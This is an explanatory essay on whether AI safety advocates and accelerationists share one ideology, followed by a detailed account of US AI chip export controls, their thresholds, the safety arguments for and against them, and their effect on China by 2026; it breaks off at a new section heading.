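# Policies on which AI safety advocates and accelerationists agreed, and what the agreement shows

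## The two camps and the claim that they share one ideology

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe, including human extinction, from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it down does more harm than the risks do. The two camps have argued in public since about 2022 over regulation, a pause in development, and whether companies should publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run it).

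In Washington, members of both the AI safety and accelerationist camps have backed limits on chip sales to China and faster permits for data centres, and have argued that the United States must beat China. At times, members of both have also backed a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as humans across most or all cognitive work. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the camps are branches of a single worldview, which would make their quarrel minor. Agreement on policy seems to support that claim, but how strongly depends on who is placed in each camp and what counts as agreement.

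### AI safety advocates

Two overlapping communities championed AI safety for years before the public took an interest. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and try to improve how people reason. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, and it supplies AI safety with much of its money and staff. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay friendly to accelerationists, compares the tech industry's early support for this work to a financier's support for the arts, with goodwill but little serious engagement. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

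People in the safety camp want different things. Pause campaigners want development to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to halt work on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt because he expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, whoever builds it. Policy researchers at nonprofits and think tanks mostly seek narrower rules, and some officials have listened. The policy analyst Jason Hausenloy (2025) credits effective altruists' lobbying with influence on the Biden administration.

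Some safety advocates build the technology themselves, and the main example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could wipe out humanity. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), the company reasons that only a laboratory with the most powerful systems can find and counter their dangers. Amodei asks governments for transparency rules now and stricter ones if evidence of specific dangers accumulates. Yudkowsky believes that Anthropic will probably get everyone killed. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer with friends at the company, describes parties where half the guests think the other half "is driving humanity extinct".

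### Accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as something of a joke. In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself "Beff Jezos" announced the movement under a name that mocks effective altruism. *Forbes* later revealed him to be Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI company called Extropic. Torres sets out his creed in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an essay from 2023. Life, on Verdon's account, arose because it is good at turning usable energy into unusable energy. Intelligence does this better, companies and markets do it better still, and a civilisation spread across galaxies would do it best of all. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. (Torres objects that the physics is speculative, and that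 Verdon slides from what is the case to what ought to be.)

Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at or near zero. Even so, according to The New Atlantis, he and his pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, though they object to letting fear guide decisions.

Investors have more influence in Washington than Verdon does. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has put "e/acc" in his online profile, but he doesn't base his argument on thermodynamics. He expects AI to cure diseases and raise productivity, and he calls preventable deaths caused by delaying AI "a form of murder". Vox also distinguishes the movement's odder founders from its mainstream, which mostly combines great optimism about AI with a libertarian dislike of regulation. Accelerationists,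 including leading investors in OpenAI, have put $100 million into Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates who would override state AI laws. Anthropic has given $20 million to a rival committee.

Hausenloy also counts Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia as accelerationists. The camp had an ally in the White House, where David Sacks, an investor and political fundraiser, was AI and crypto "czar" in 2025. An investor who wants fewer rules, a chip company that wants more customers and a founder who wants to help the universe consume more energy will not always support the same bill.

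### China hawks

China hawks are politicians and officials who put weakening China's military and technological position first, whatever they think of AI risk, and they belong to neither camp. Hausenloy traces the group partly to the first Trump administration, but he also includes Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser. He divides the hawks into a wing that wants to accelerate America, with quicker permits and fewer rules, and a wing that wants to obstruct China by keeping chips, model weights and training methods out of Chinese hands. In his account, the more an official worries that the United States could lose control of its own AI systems, the more that official favors obstruction.

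A hawk can therefore side with accelerationists on permits and with safety advocates on chips without contradiction. Hausenloy also names Amodei as an ally of the hawks. He treats the populist right, centered on figures such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, as a separate group. Its religious wing objects to Californian engineers building "machine gods", and its working-class wing fears for its jobs.

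### The shared-ideology thesis

Gebru and Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven ideologies that, they argue, drive the race to build AGI. Transhumanism is the project of remaking human beings with technology, and extropianism was its first organised form, strongly libertarian. Singularitarianism adds the expectation that self-improving AI will transform everything, and cosmism adds the hope of spreading through the universe and re-engineering it. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The acronym began as a way to shorten a draft. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom alone had ties to all seven ideologies, and that listing them after every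 name had made the draft unmanageable.

Torres's 2023 essay in Truthdig applies the idea to the two camps. Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet square, accelerationism and EA would be "about an inch apart", and both would be about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. Torres calls the quarrel between the camps a "family dispute". Torres adds that "EA" is a loose name for the cautious side, since many effective altruists care about poverty or animals and have little interest in AGI, and that it is the longtermists who are so close to e/acc. Three years later, Torres told Religion News Service that the camps differ over timing but share the ultimate goal of colonising space and building "a sprawling, multigalactic civilization".

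The thesis that the two camps share one ideology combines separate claims about their origins, goals and conduct, any of which could be true without the others.

The strongest evidence for a shared ideology concerns its origins. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, who gave AGI its name, made contact through the Extropians' mailing list, as Torres recounts in Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*. Yudkowsky's research institute began in 2000 with the mission "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence", though he later changed his mind. Verdon took his company's name from the Extropians and says that e/acc has "pinches of cosmism". Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* traces the lineage further back, to the eugenicists who developed transhumanism in the twentieth century. All this evidence is about founders and writers, and an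 official who wants data centres to get their permits sooner may have no connection to these ideas.

On goals, Torres mostly sets quotations side by side. William MacAskill, a founder of both EA and longtermism, makes "a moral case for space settlement"; Verdon wants humanity to travel between the stars. Toby Ord, another founder of EA, proposes a new top rung for the Kardashev scale, a civilisation that harnesses the energy of the entire universe. Both sides expect descendants who may not be biological. There is one awkward spot, which Torres does not hide. Verdon wants to maximise the use of energy, while longtermists want to maximise value, for instance the total of pleasurable experience. Torres answers that the first "might be the best way" to get the second. It might. But the two targets come apart in a case that worries Bostrom, where machines replace biological minds and no machine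 is conscious. He classes that as an existential catastrophe, though a civilisation of unconscious machines could burn through energy very well. (Verdon and a colleague also call the loss of consciousness the worst outcome. That helps Torres, but it sits oddly with the thermodynamics.)

Gebru argues the claim about conduct most forcefully. In the Truthdig conversation, she describes a cycle in which people who fear AGI respond by founding a company to build it. Elon Musk and others started OpenAI because they were alarmed by Google's purchase of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Staff who thought OpenAI was too careless left to start Anthropic. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and then announced a new company, xAI. Gebru calls utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given her argument some support by crediting Yudkowsky, who warns of AGI's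 dangers, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

The *First Monday* paper adds that such companies benefit from presenting AGI as a safety problem. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they can pose as guardians of humanity while releasing unsafe products and escaping blame for present harms. This criticism applies much more to the laboratories than to pause campaigners, who do not build AI systems. Gebru and Torres also grant that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews".

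Torres concedes that the camps differ on the size of the risk and the role of government. Accelerationists think the danger from AGI is very low or nonexistent, while many longtermists think it is high enough to justify a pause or a ban. Most accelerationists are libertarians who favour open release so that a thousand good AGIs can counter one dangerous one, whereas longtermists want the state to regulate anyone who tries to build AGI. Torres plays down the disagreement about government by arguing that longtermists are mostly libertarians too, except on AGI and a few other technologies. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, called himself "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI.

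That exception is very large, because the two camps argue mostly about whether AGI might kill everyone and whether governments should stop companies from building it.

### Brennan's objection

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. The label also groups Yudkowsky, who thinks that nobody currently knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, with Andreessen, who thinks that delay kills the sick and the hungry. Speaking to Religion News Service in 2026, Brennan described what "seems like an important disagreement." Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect something able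 to kill everyone or to turn the asteroid belt into a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy.

The best reply to Brennan is in Brennan's own essay, which grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can only have this argument because they share some unusual premises. Both think human minds are not special, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI is among the technologies that matter most, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, free speech and equal laws. In 2026 Brennan went a little further and said that many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen precisely because their views are so close to his.

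This is a substantial concession, and it fits Torres's map fairly well. It also shows the map's limits, since two American parties that look identical to the peasant can still disagree about nearly every bill. Andreessen may not belong where Torres put him, as Brennan once did. He dismisses the fear of killer AI as a "category error" because AI is only mathematics and code, which makes him sound like someone promoting a commercial technology like the internet. But he also writes that AI will help people achieve interstellar travel.

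One problem with the TESCREAL label is how broadly it can be applied. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies in the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of them. The second definition covers far more people, so meeting it shows far less about what a person believes. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands of AI's history that do not fit. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, shares Gebru and Torres's low opinion of the ideologies and finds the term essential for following a debate that otherwise looks "esoteric, if not entirely insane".

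Open hostility between the camps does not settle whether they share one ideology, as Torres claims, either, because groups with a common ideology can also fight viciously. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, Andreessen blamed "an apocalypse cult" and Yudkowsky put some of the blame on accelerationists.

### Three levels of agreement

Two groups agree on a *policy* when they back the same bill or rule. They agree on *reasons* when they back it because they expect and want the same effect. They agree on an *ultimate goal* when they want the same long-run future.

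Torres and Yudkowsky favor the same policy, or nearly the same. Torres, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause. They even share a reason, since both expect the race to AGI to end in human extinction. Yet Torres regards Yudkowsky's hoped-for future among the stars as a dangerous mirage, and nobody would call their views branches of one ideology. Carlson, who has asked on a podcast why people don't "just blow up the data centers", holds a policy position close to Yudkowsky's but comes to it from a different outlook than either of them.

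People can also share a goal and disagree on policy. On Torres's own account, longtermists and e/accs want the same future but take opposite positions on whether to pause. The thesis is mainly about ultimate goals, while votes, lobbying and endorsements are evidence about policy, and agreement on policy need not come from a shared goal. The reasons people state for their positions lie between goals and policy and are the most useful evidence, though people who want something from Congress tend to give reasons that appeal to its members.

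### Where Anthropic and OpenAI belong

Anyone counting agreements between the camps must also decide where to place OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known laboratories, because both warn of AGI while trying to build it. Leaders of both companies signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Vox places Anthropic towards the cautious end of a spectrum and OpenAI, along with Meta and Google, nearer the accelerationist end. Torres separates the two less clearly. They call Anthropic "essentially an EA company", but in 2023 they thought that Altman still partly belonged to the AI safety camp. Yudkowsky is unlikely to consider a company an ally if he expects it to get everyone killed.

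The companies' conduct has not made it easier to sort them into camps. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models once their abilities exceeded its capacity to understand and control them, citing competition and the lack of regulation. Soon afterwards OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon of a kind that Anthropic had refused, and Fortune (2026) reported a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater". If he is right, OpenAI's talk of safety is not evidence of which camp it belongs to. Some accelerationists similarly accuse Anthropic of calling for regulation in order to burden smaller rivals.

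Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI back the same policy. If Anthropic is a safety advocate and OpenAI an accelerationist, their agreement crosses the camps and seems to favour the shared-ideology thesis. If both belong to the same camp, their agreement has no bearing on the thesis. If both are mainly businesses that need chips, electricity and government contracts, their agreement may reflect only those shared needs. Similarly, a feud between them could be a clash of worldviews, a dispute within one camp or ordinary competition, depending on how the companies are classified. Believers and sceptics can therefore each easily choose the labels that support their view of the thesis.

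It helps to name each laboratory separately and not treat either as representing a camp, but the two can't be fully separated because people and money connect the laboratories to the camps. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder in effective altruism, and was among Anthropic's early backers. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

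## How chip export controls work and why safety advocates supported them

Export controls forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a government licence for each sale. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. China hawks wanted this for military reasons. Many safety advocates also came to support it, for mostly non-military reasons that sometimes conflict with one another.

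### Why chips make a good target

AI chips are easier for a government to control than algorithms, which it can do little about once they are published. A chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and very few companies can produce one.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI laboratories use but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's best processors. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress think tank, notes that Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell generation both depend on TSMC's 4-nanometre process. TSMC buys its machines from a few toolmakers, mainly in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The scarcest machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns, and one Dutch company,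 ASML, makes all of them.

So two or three governments working together can keep a country from making the most advanced chips. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who firmly supports the controls, told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from making frontier chips at scale. The Dutch and Japanese governments have worked with Washington since 2022 to restrict other chipmaking machinery, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, though Feith complains that their companies still sell China far too much of it. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified that memory as the bottleneck for the Ascend, the AI chip made by the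 Chinese company Huawei.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and the machinery for making advanced chips. Its stated reasons were military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau's rule revising the controls a year later, says such chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants AI in order to surpass the military power of the United States and its allies. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, puts more emphasis on AI itself. In a remark in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, he says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that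 advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, since training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 the Bureau closed this gap by dropping the connection-speed test, as National Law Review reported. It kept the old limit on performance and added a limit on performance density, which is performance per unit of chip area. The Bureau explained, in a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that chips below the old limits were still useful for training. The density limit prevents a manufacturer from splitting a powerful processor into several small ones, each under the performance limit, for the customer to recombine.

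When a seller applies to ship covered chips to China, the Bureau starts from a presumption that it will refuse. (In January 2026 the Trump administration moved to case-by-case decisions for certain chips, as CEPA's *US Chips and China* recounts.)

The rules would have little effect if they covered only exports from the United States, because TSMC can ship chips directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US law to certain goods that foreign factories make using American technology, software or equipment, and practically every advanced chip factory uses some. The 2023 revision applies the rule anywhere in the world if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, because the Bureau feared that Chinese firms would otherwise set up data centres in third countries and train their models there. The Bureau also advised chip factories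 to suspect that they need a licence if a Chinese-owned customer orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and high-bandwidth memory.

### The thresholds, and how the H20 slipped under them

The 2023 rule measures chips by two numbers. Total processing performance combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on:

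*total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the step that makes up most of the work in a neural network. The formula doubles this figure because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. In practice, one multiplies the speed on the data sheet by the bit length, using the highest result if the chip can work at several bit lengths. The rule ignores the faster speeds Nvidia advertises that depend on skipping zeros. In the Bureau's example, 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gives 4,800, as does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

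*performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres*

A data-centre chip falls under the controls if it fits any row of this table:

| Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The Bureau created an exception for data-centre chips in the last two rows if the seller notifies it first. The rule covers gaming chips and others not meant for data centres only at 4,800 or more.

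The H100 exceeded the limits by too much for a small adjustment to have made it exportable to China. It performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 16,000. That is more than three times the 4,800 limit and about ten times the 1,600 limit, which is presumably the one IFP means when it says the chip exceeds the thresholds almost tenfold. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* gives the area of a Hopper chip as roughly 800 square millimetres, which makes the H100's performance density about 20.

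Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed in trillions by the number of bits gives 2,368 in both cases (296 × 8 and 148 × 16). On a chip of 800 square millimetres, dividing that figure by the area gives a density of 2.96.

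The H20 therefore fits none of the rows. It is far too slow for the first and not dense enough for the second. It falls 32 points short of the third row's threshold of 2,400, a gap of a little over one per cent. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) gives the same limit in the units engineers use, 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and lists the H20 at 148. The H20's density is also a little below the fourth row's minimum of 3.2.

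Nvidia could sell the H20 partly because so much of the chip was switched off. Wccftech reports that only 78 of the 144 core clusters in the full Hopper design are active in the H20, but the rule counts the processor's whole area, including the idle parts, when calculating performance density. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have needed a licence or an exception.

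The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's performance by the government's measure. Yet SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running large language models. Running a finished model usually depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory than on how fast it can calculate, and neither of the government's formulas includes memory. The thresholds therefore restricted chips for training more tightly than chips for running finished models.

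### The AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024, American officials were worried about chips reaching China through other countries. The Biden administration responded in January 2025, in its last days, with the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the rule's three tiers of countries.

Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, formed the first tier and could buy unlimited chips. Most countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Yemen, were in the second tier. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Buyers could also get up to about 1,700 without a licence, and these did not count against the cap. A company from a second-tier country could accumulate up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027 if it met strict security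 conditions and reduced its dependence on Chinese suppliers. The third tier was China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes, whose applications the Bureau would refuse by default.

American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and three-quarters in first-tier countries. They could place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. They also had to report on chip installations and notify the government when training an advanced model. The rule set the frontier at 10²⁶ training operations, about ten times what models such as GPT-4 had used. Its stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

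The caps were tighter than they looked because the rule set them in total processing performance, so newer, more powerful chips used up the allowance faster. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s had the same performance as about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, unless the developer published them. CSIS thought this gave middle-tier countries an incentive to turn to open models, a field in which China was strong. For safety advocates, this side effect was especially unfortunate, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

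### Four safety arguments for controls

Each additional developer of dangerous AI adds to the risk that someone will cut corners, lose control of a system or let somebody misuse it. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a Substack essay for people who work on AI policy, similarly argues that the spread of powerful AI increases the risk of human extinction and that controls slow the spread. The essay compares this to preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons while cooperating with them on reactor safety and waste. It acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that people may agree it would be safer for fewer actors to control powerful AI without agreeing on who those actors should be.

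The number of frontier developers also makes the safety argument harder to defend. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. By that count, perfect controls would have removed one of four to six developers. Supporters therefore have to argue that the Chinese developer matters more than the others, perhaps because Congress can regulate American companies but not DeepSeek.

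One common objection to slowing AI development is that China would overtake the United States. Export controls can reduce that risk by extending the American lead. If the lead were two years, American laboratories could use some of that time to test their systems and make them controllable. But the controls don't make a pause any more likely, because a lead over China does not give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and it cited competition when it dropped its training pledge. Unless the government makes all the American companies slow down together, the likely result of a national lead is that they race one another with more chips.

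*Leverage.* China wants the chips, so the United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for joint limits on dangerous AI. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments historically adjusted export controls when an adversary's behaviour or the technology changed, and did not use them to bargain. A president willing to trade them may also prefer something other than AI safety in return, such as a better deal on tariffs. Leverage also conflicts with the previous argument, because using it means selling China the chips that the United States has to withhold to keep its lead.

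One argument for export controls is that they help detect cheating on any agreement to limit AI. Inspectors cannot see an algorithm, but frontier training takes many chips, which come from a few factories and run in large buildings that draw a lot of power. Licences, customer checks and reports on installations leave a record of where the chips went. This argument applies whether the goal is a treaty with China or competition with it, so it is the natural one for people who want a global pause. Smuggling weakens it more than it weakens the other arguments for controls, because smuggled chips are missing from everybody's count. Better algorithms also weaken it, because if developers learn to do more with fewer chips, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says they already have, inspectors need to watch ever smaller clusters.

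### Amodei's case

The best-known defence of the controls by the head of a laboratory is Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), which argued that DeepSeek's R1 had made them more important. R1, a reasoning model released that month, matched OpenAI's o1 on some tasks at what looked like a fraction of the cost, and many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

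Amodei's argument starts from two trends. Models steadily improve as developers use more computing power to train them. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power, which he guesses cuts the cost of a given level of ability by a factor of about four each year. Companies put the savings into training smarter models, so efficiency gains do not reduce the demand for chips.

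By this measure, Amodei says, DeepSeek's costs were roughly on trend. V3, the model R1 was built on, came out about a year after the American models it resembled, so one would expect it to cost three or four times less. It was also somewhat worse, which Amodei generously counts as another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. DeepSeek also reportedly owned 50,000 Hopper chips worth around a billion dollars, which Amodei thinks was within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories had.

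He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its AI to military use. Without them, China would fall behind and the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, the United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could decide which of these outcomes happened.

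In the essay, he is not very worried about smuggling. DeepSeek seemed to have H800s that it bought before the 2023 ban, H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that were probably smuggled. He reasons that if the controls were useless, it would have had only H100s. He grants that traders can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but thinks it would be hard to hide ten billion dollars' worth.

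Amodei's essay does not mention the danger that people might lose control of AI. In a footnote, he gives the aim as preventing military dominance by China, which he says should still share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine. He wants to use the lead to go faster and stay ahead, whereas the second safety argument would use it to slow down. A China hawk with no interest in AI risk could agree with nearly all of the essay. People who cite it as a safety advocate's endorsement of export controls are right that Amodei is a safety advocate, but the argument he makes here is not a safety argument.

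A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, raised a different objection, that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost at once. Another replied that a thief would probably still lack the computing power to run enough copies to compete. The reply is reasonable, but it means the controls would only keep a thief from using the model on a large scale, not from having it. The 2023 thresholds allowed exports of the H20, a chip suited to that kind of use.

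### Objections from within the safety community

Zilan Qian objects to calling export controls "AI safety". She says American researchers sometimes assume that Chinese colleagues will support or even help with work on the controls, as though it served everyone, while the Chinese side sees a policy that favours America. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay written in reply to Qian, paraphrases her as saying that Western advice about safety then sounds like medical advice from "the person who just stabbed you in the chest".

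The essay replies that different people can work on containment and engagement. The US government and the think tank RAND work on controls, while METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia, which works on AI safety in China, talk to Chinese developers. Some of those talks, such as those on safety frameworks, made progress while the controls were in force. The essay adds that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe and don't need Westerners to explain the danger. Still, it concedes that containment makes engagement somewhat harder and that the safety case for holding back today's Chinese models is unclear.

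It also proposes a compromise in which China could buy no chips, but Chinese companies could rent plenty of computing power through the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous work. Feith considers remote access a loophole and wants Congress to close it. People who mainly fear an unsupervised training run should like the cloud, because the data centre's owner can watch what happens there and shut it down, while people who mainly fear Chinese power should hate it. The two groups agree completely on chip sales, and their different reasons become noticeable only over cloud access.

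Other critics in the community think that controls intensify the race that safety advocates say they fear. They argue that cutting a rival off from a vital technology is a hostile act, and that the rival will probably respond by trying harder. Supporters answer that the race was coming anyway and that a slower opponent is better than a fast one. Neither side can test what would have happened without the controls, and much of the disagreement is about whether a joint pause with China is possible. Someone who thinks it is, and wants it above everything else, might reasonably offer to ease the controls to start negotiations, while someone who thinks it is hopeless would see a larger American lead as the best option left. Pause campaigners and policy researchers can therefore disagree about the controls even when they agree about how dangerous AI is.

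The case for export controls also depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Brookings discusses the argument that strict controls make sense if AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, because a rival could not quickly imitate it, and raises the possibility that looser controls would be right if progress levels off. A few years' delay might be decisive in the first case, but in the second it would mostly lose Nvidia customers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler accepted that nobody knows how close superintelligence is, but still thought the arguments against selling chips "just don't make sense", even though people whose judgement he respected were making them. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, another post on the forum, argues that chips will go wherever they earn the most. It compares chip policy to the filter in an overfull water jug,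 which slightly changes the water levels above and below it but doesn't stop the flow.

The last major objection is that controls teach China to do without American chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* grants that the controls bought time but says they also created a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence. If so, the controls use up the leverage they give Washington, and inspectors would one day have to count chips from factories outside its control. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips began before the controls. IFP adds that Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, so American chips would increase China's supply while Beijing kept subsidising its own industry. These are good replies to the claim that selling chips would stop China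 from building its own industry. They are less convincing on whether the controls sped that industry up, because the controls could have strengthened a desire for self-reliance that China already had.

### How far the controls had held China back by 2026

The United States is far ahead of China in AI hardware. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's newest Ascend still lagged behind the H100 of 2022. The gap in quantity is even larger. He cited IFP's estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent as much. Feith is an advocate, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, who have little reason to praise American policy, have also named the shortage of advanced chips as their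 main constraint.

IFP also estimated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption of no smuggling. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 per H100, the median comes to over $16 billion. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so the actual cost may have been lower, but Amodei's guess that $10 billion worth of chips would be hard to hide looks optimistic.

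Chinese firms also had a legal way to get chips. The Biden administration had made the restrictions on Chinese-owned firms abroad part of the Diffusion Rule, and when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, the restrictions apparently lapsed too. Feith says that Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia and Singapore could then buy servers full of Blackwell chips until the Bureau issued a clarification on 31 May 2026.

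The progress of Chinese models makes the controls look less effective. In early 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek's V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that Huawei's replacements for American chips were entering mass production and that China's most capable laboratory was launching frontier models on Chinese silicon. This weakens the first safety argument, since the controls did not keep China out of the group of countries with advanced models. It is less of a problem for Amodei's argument, because he predicted that the shortage would constrain China when the best systems needed millions of chips. Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which Chinese laboratories send American models huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. Limits on chip sales do not prevent this. According to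 American Action Forum, the Trump administration went beyond chips in 2026 and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

By then Beijing was causing some of the shortage. Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. Washington had agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, but none had reached China by April 2026. Feith thinks this may be due as much to Chinese resistance as to American discipline. The size of the shortage in 2026 therefore does not show how much of it the American controls caused.

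## The dispute over chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

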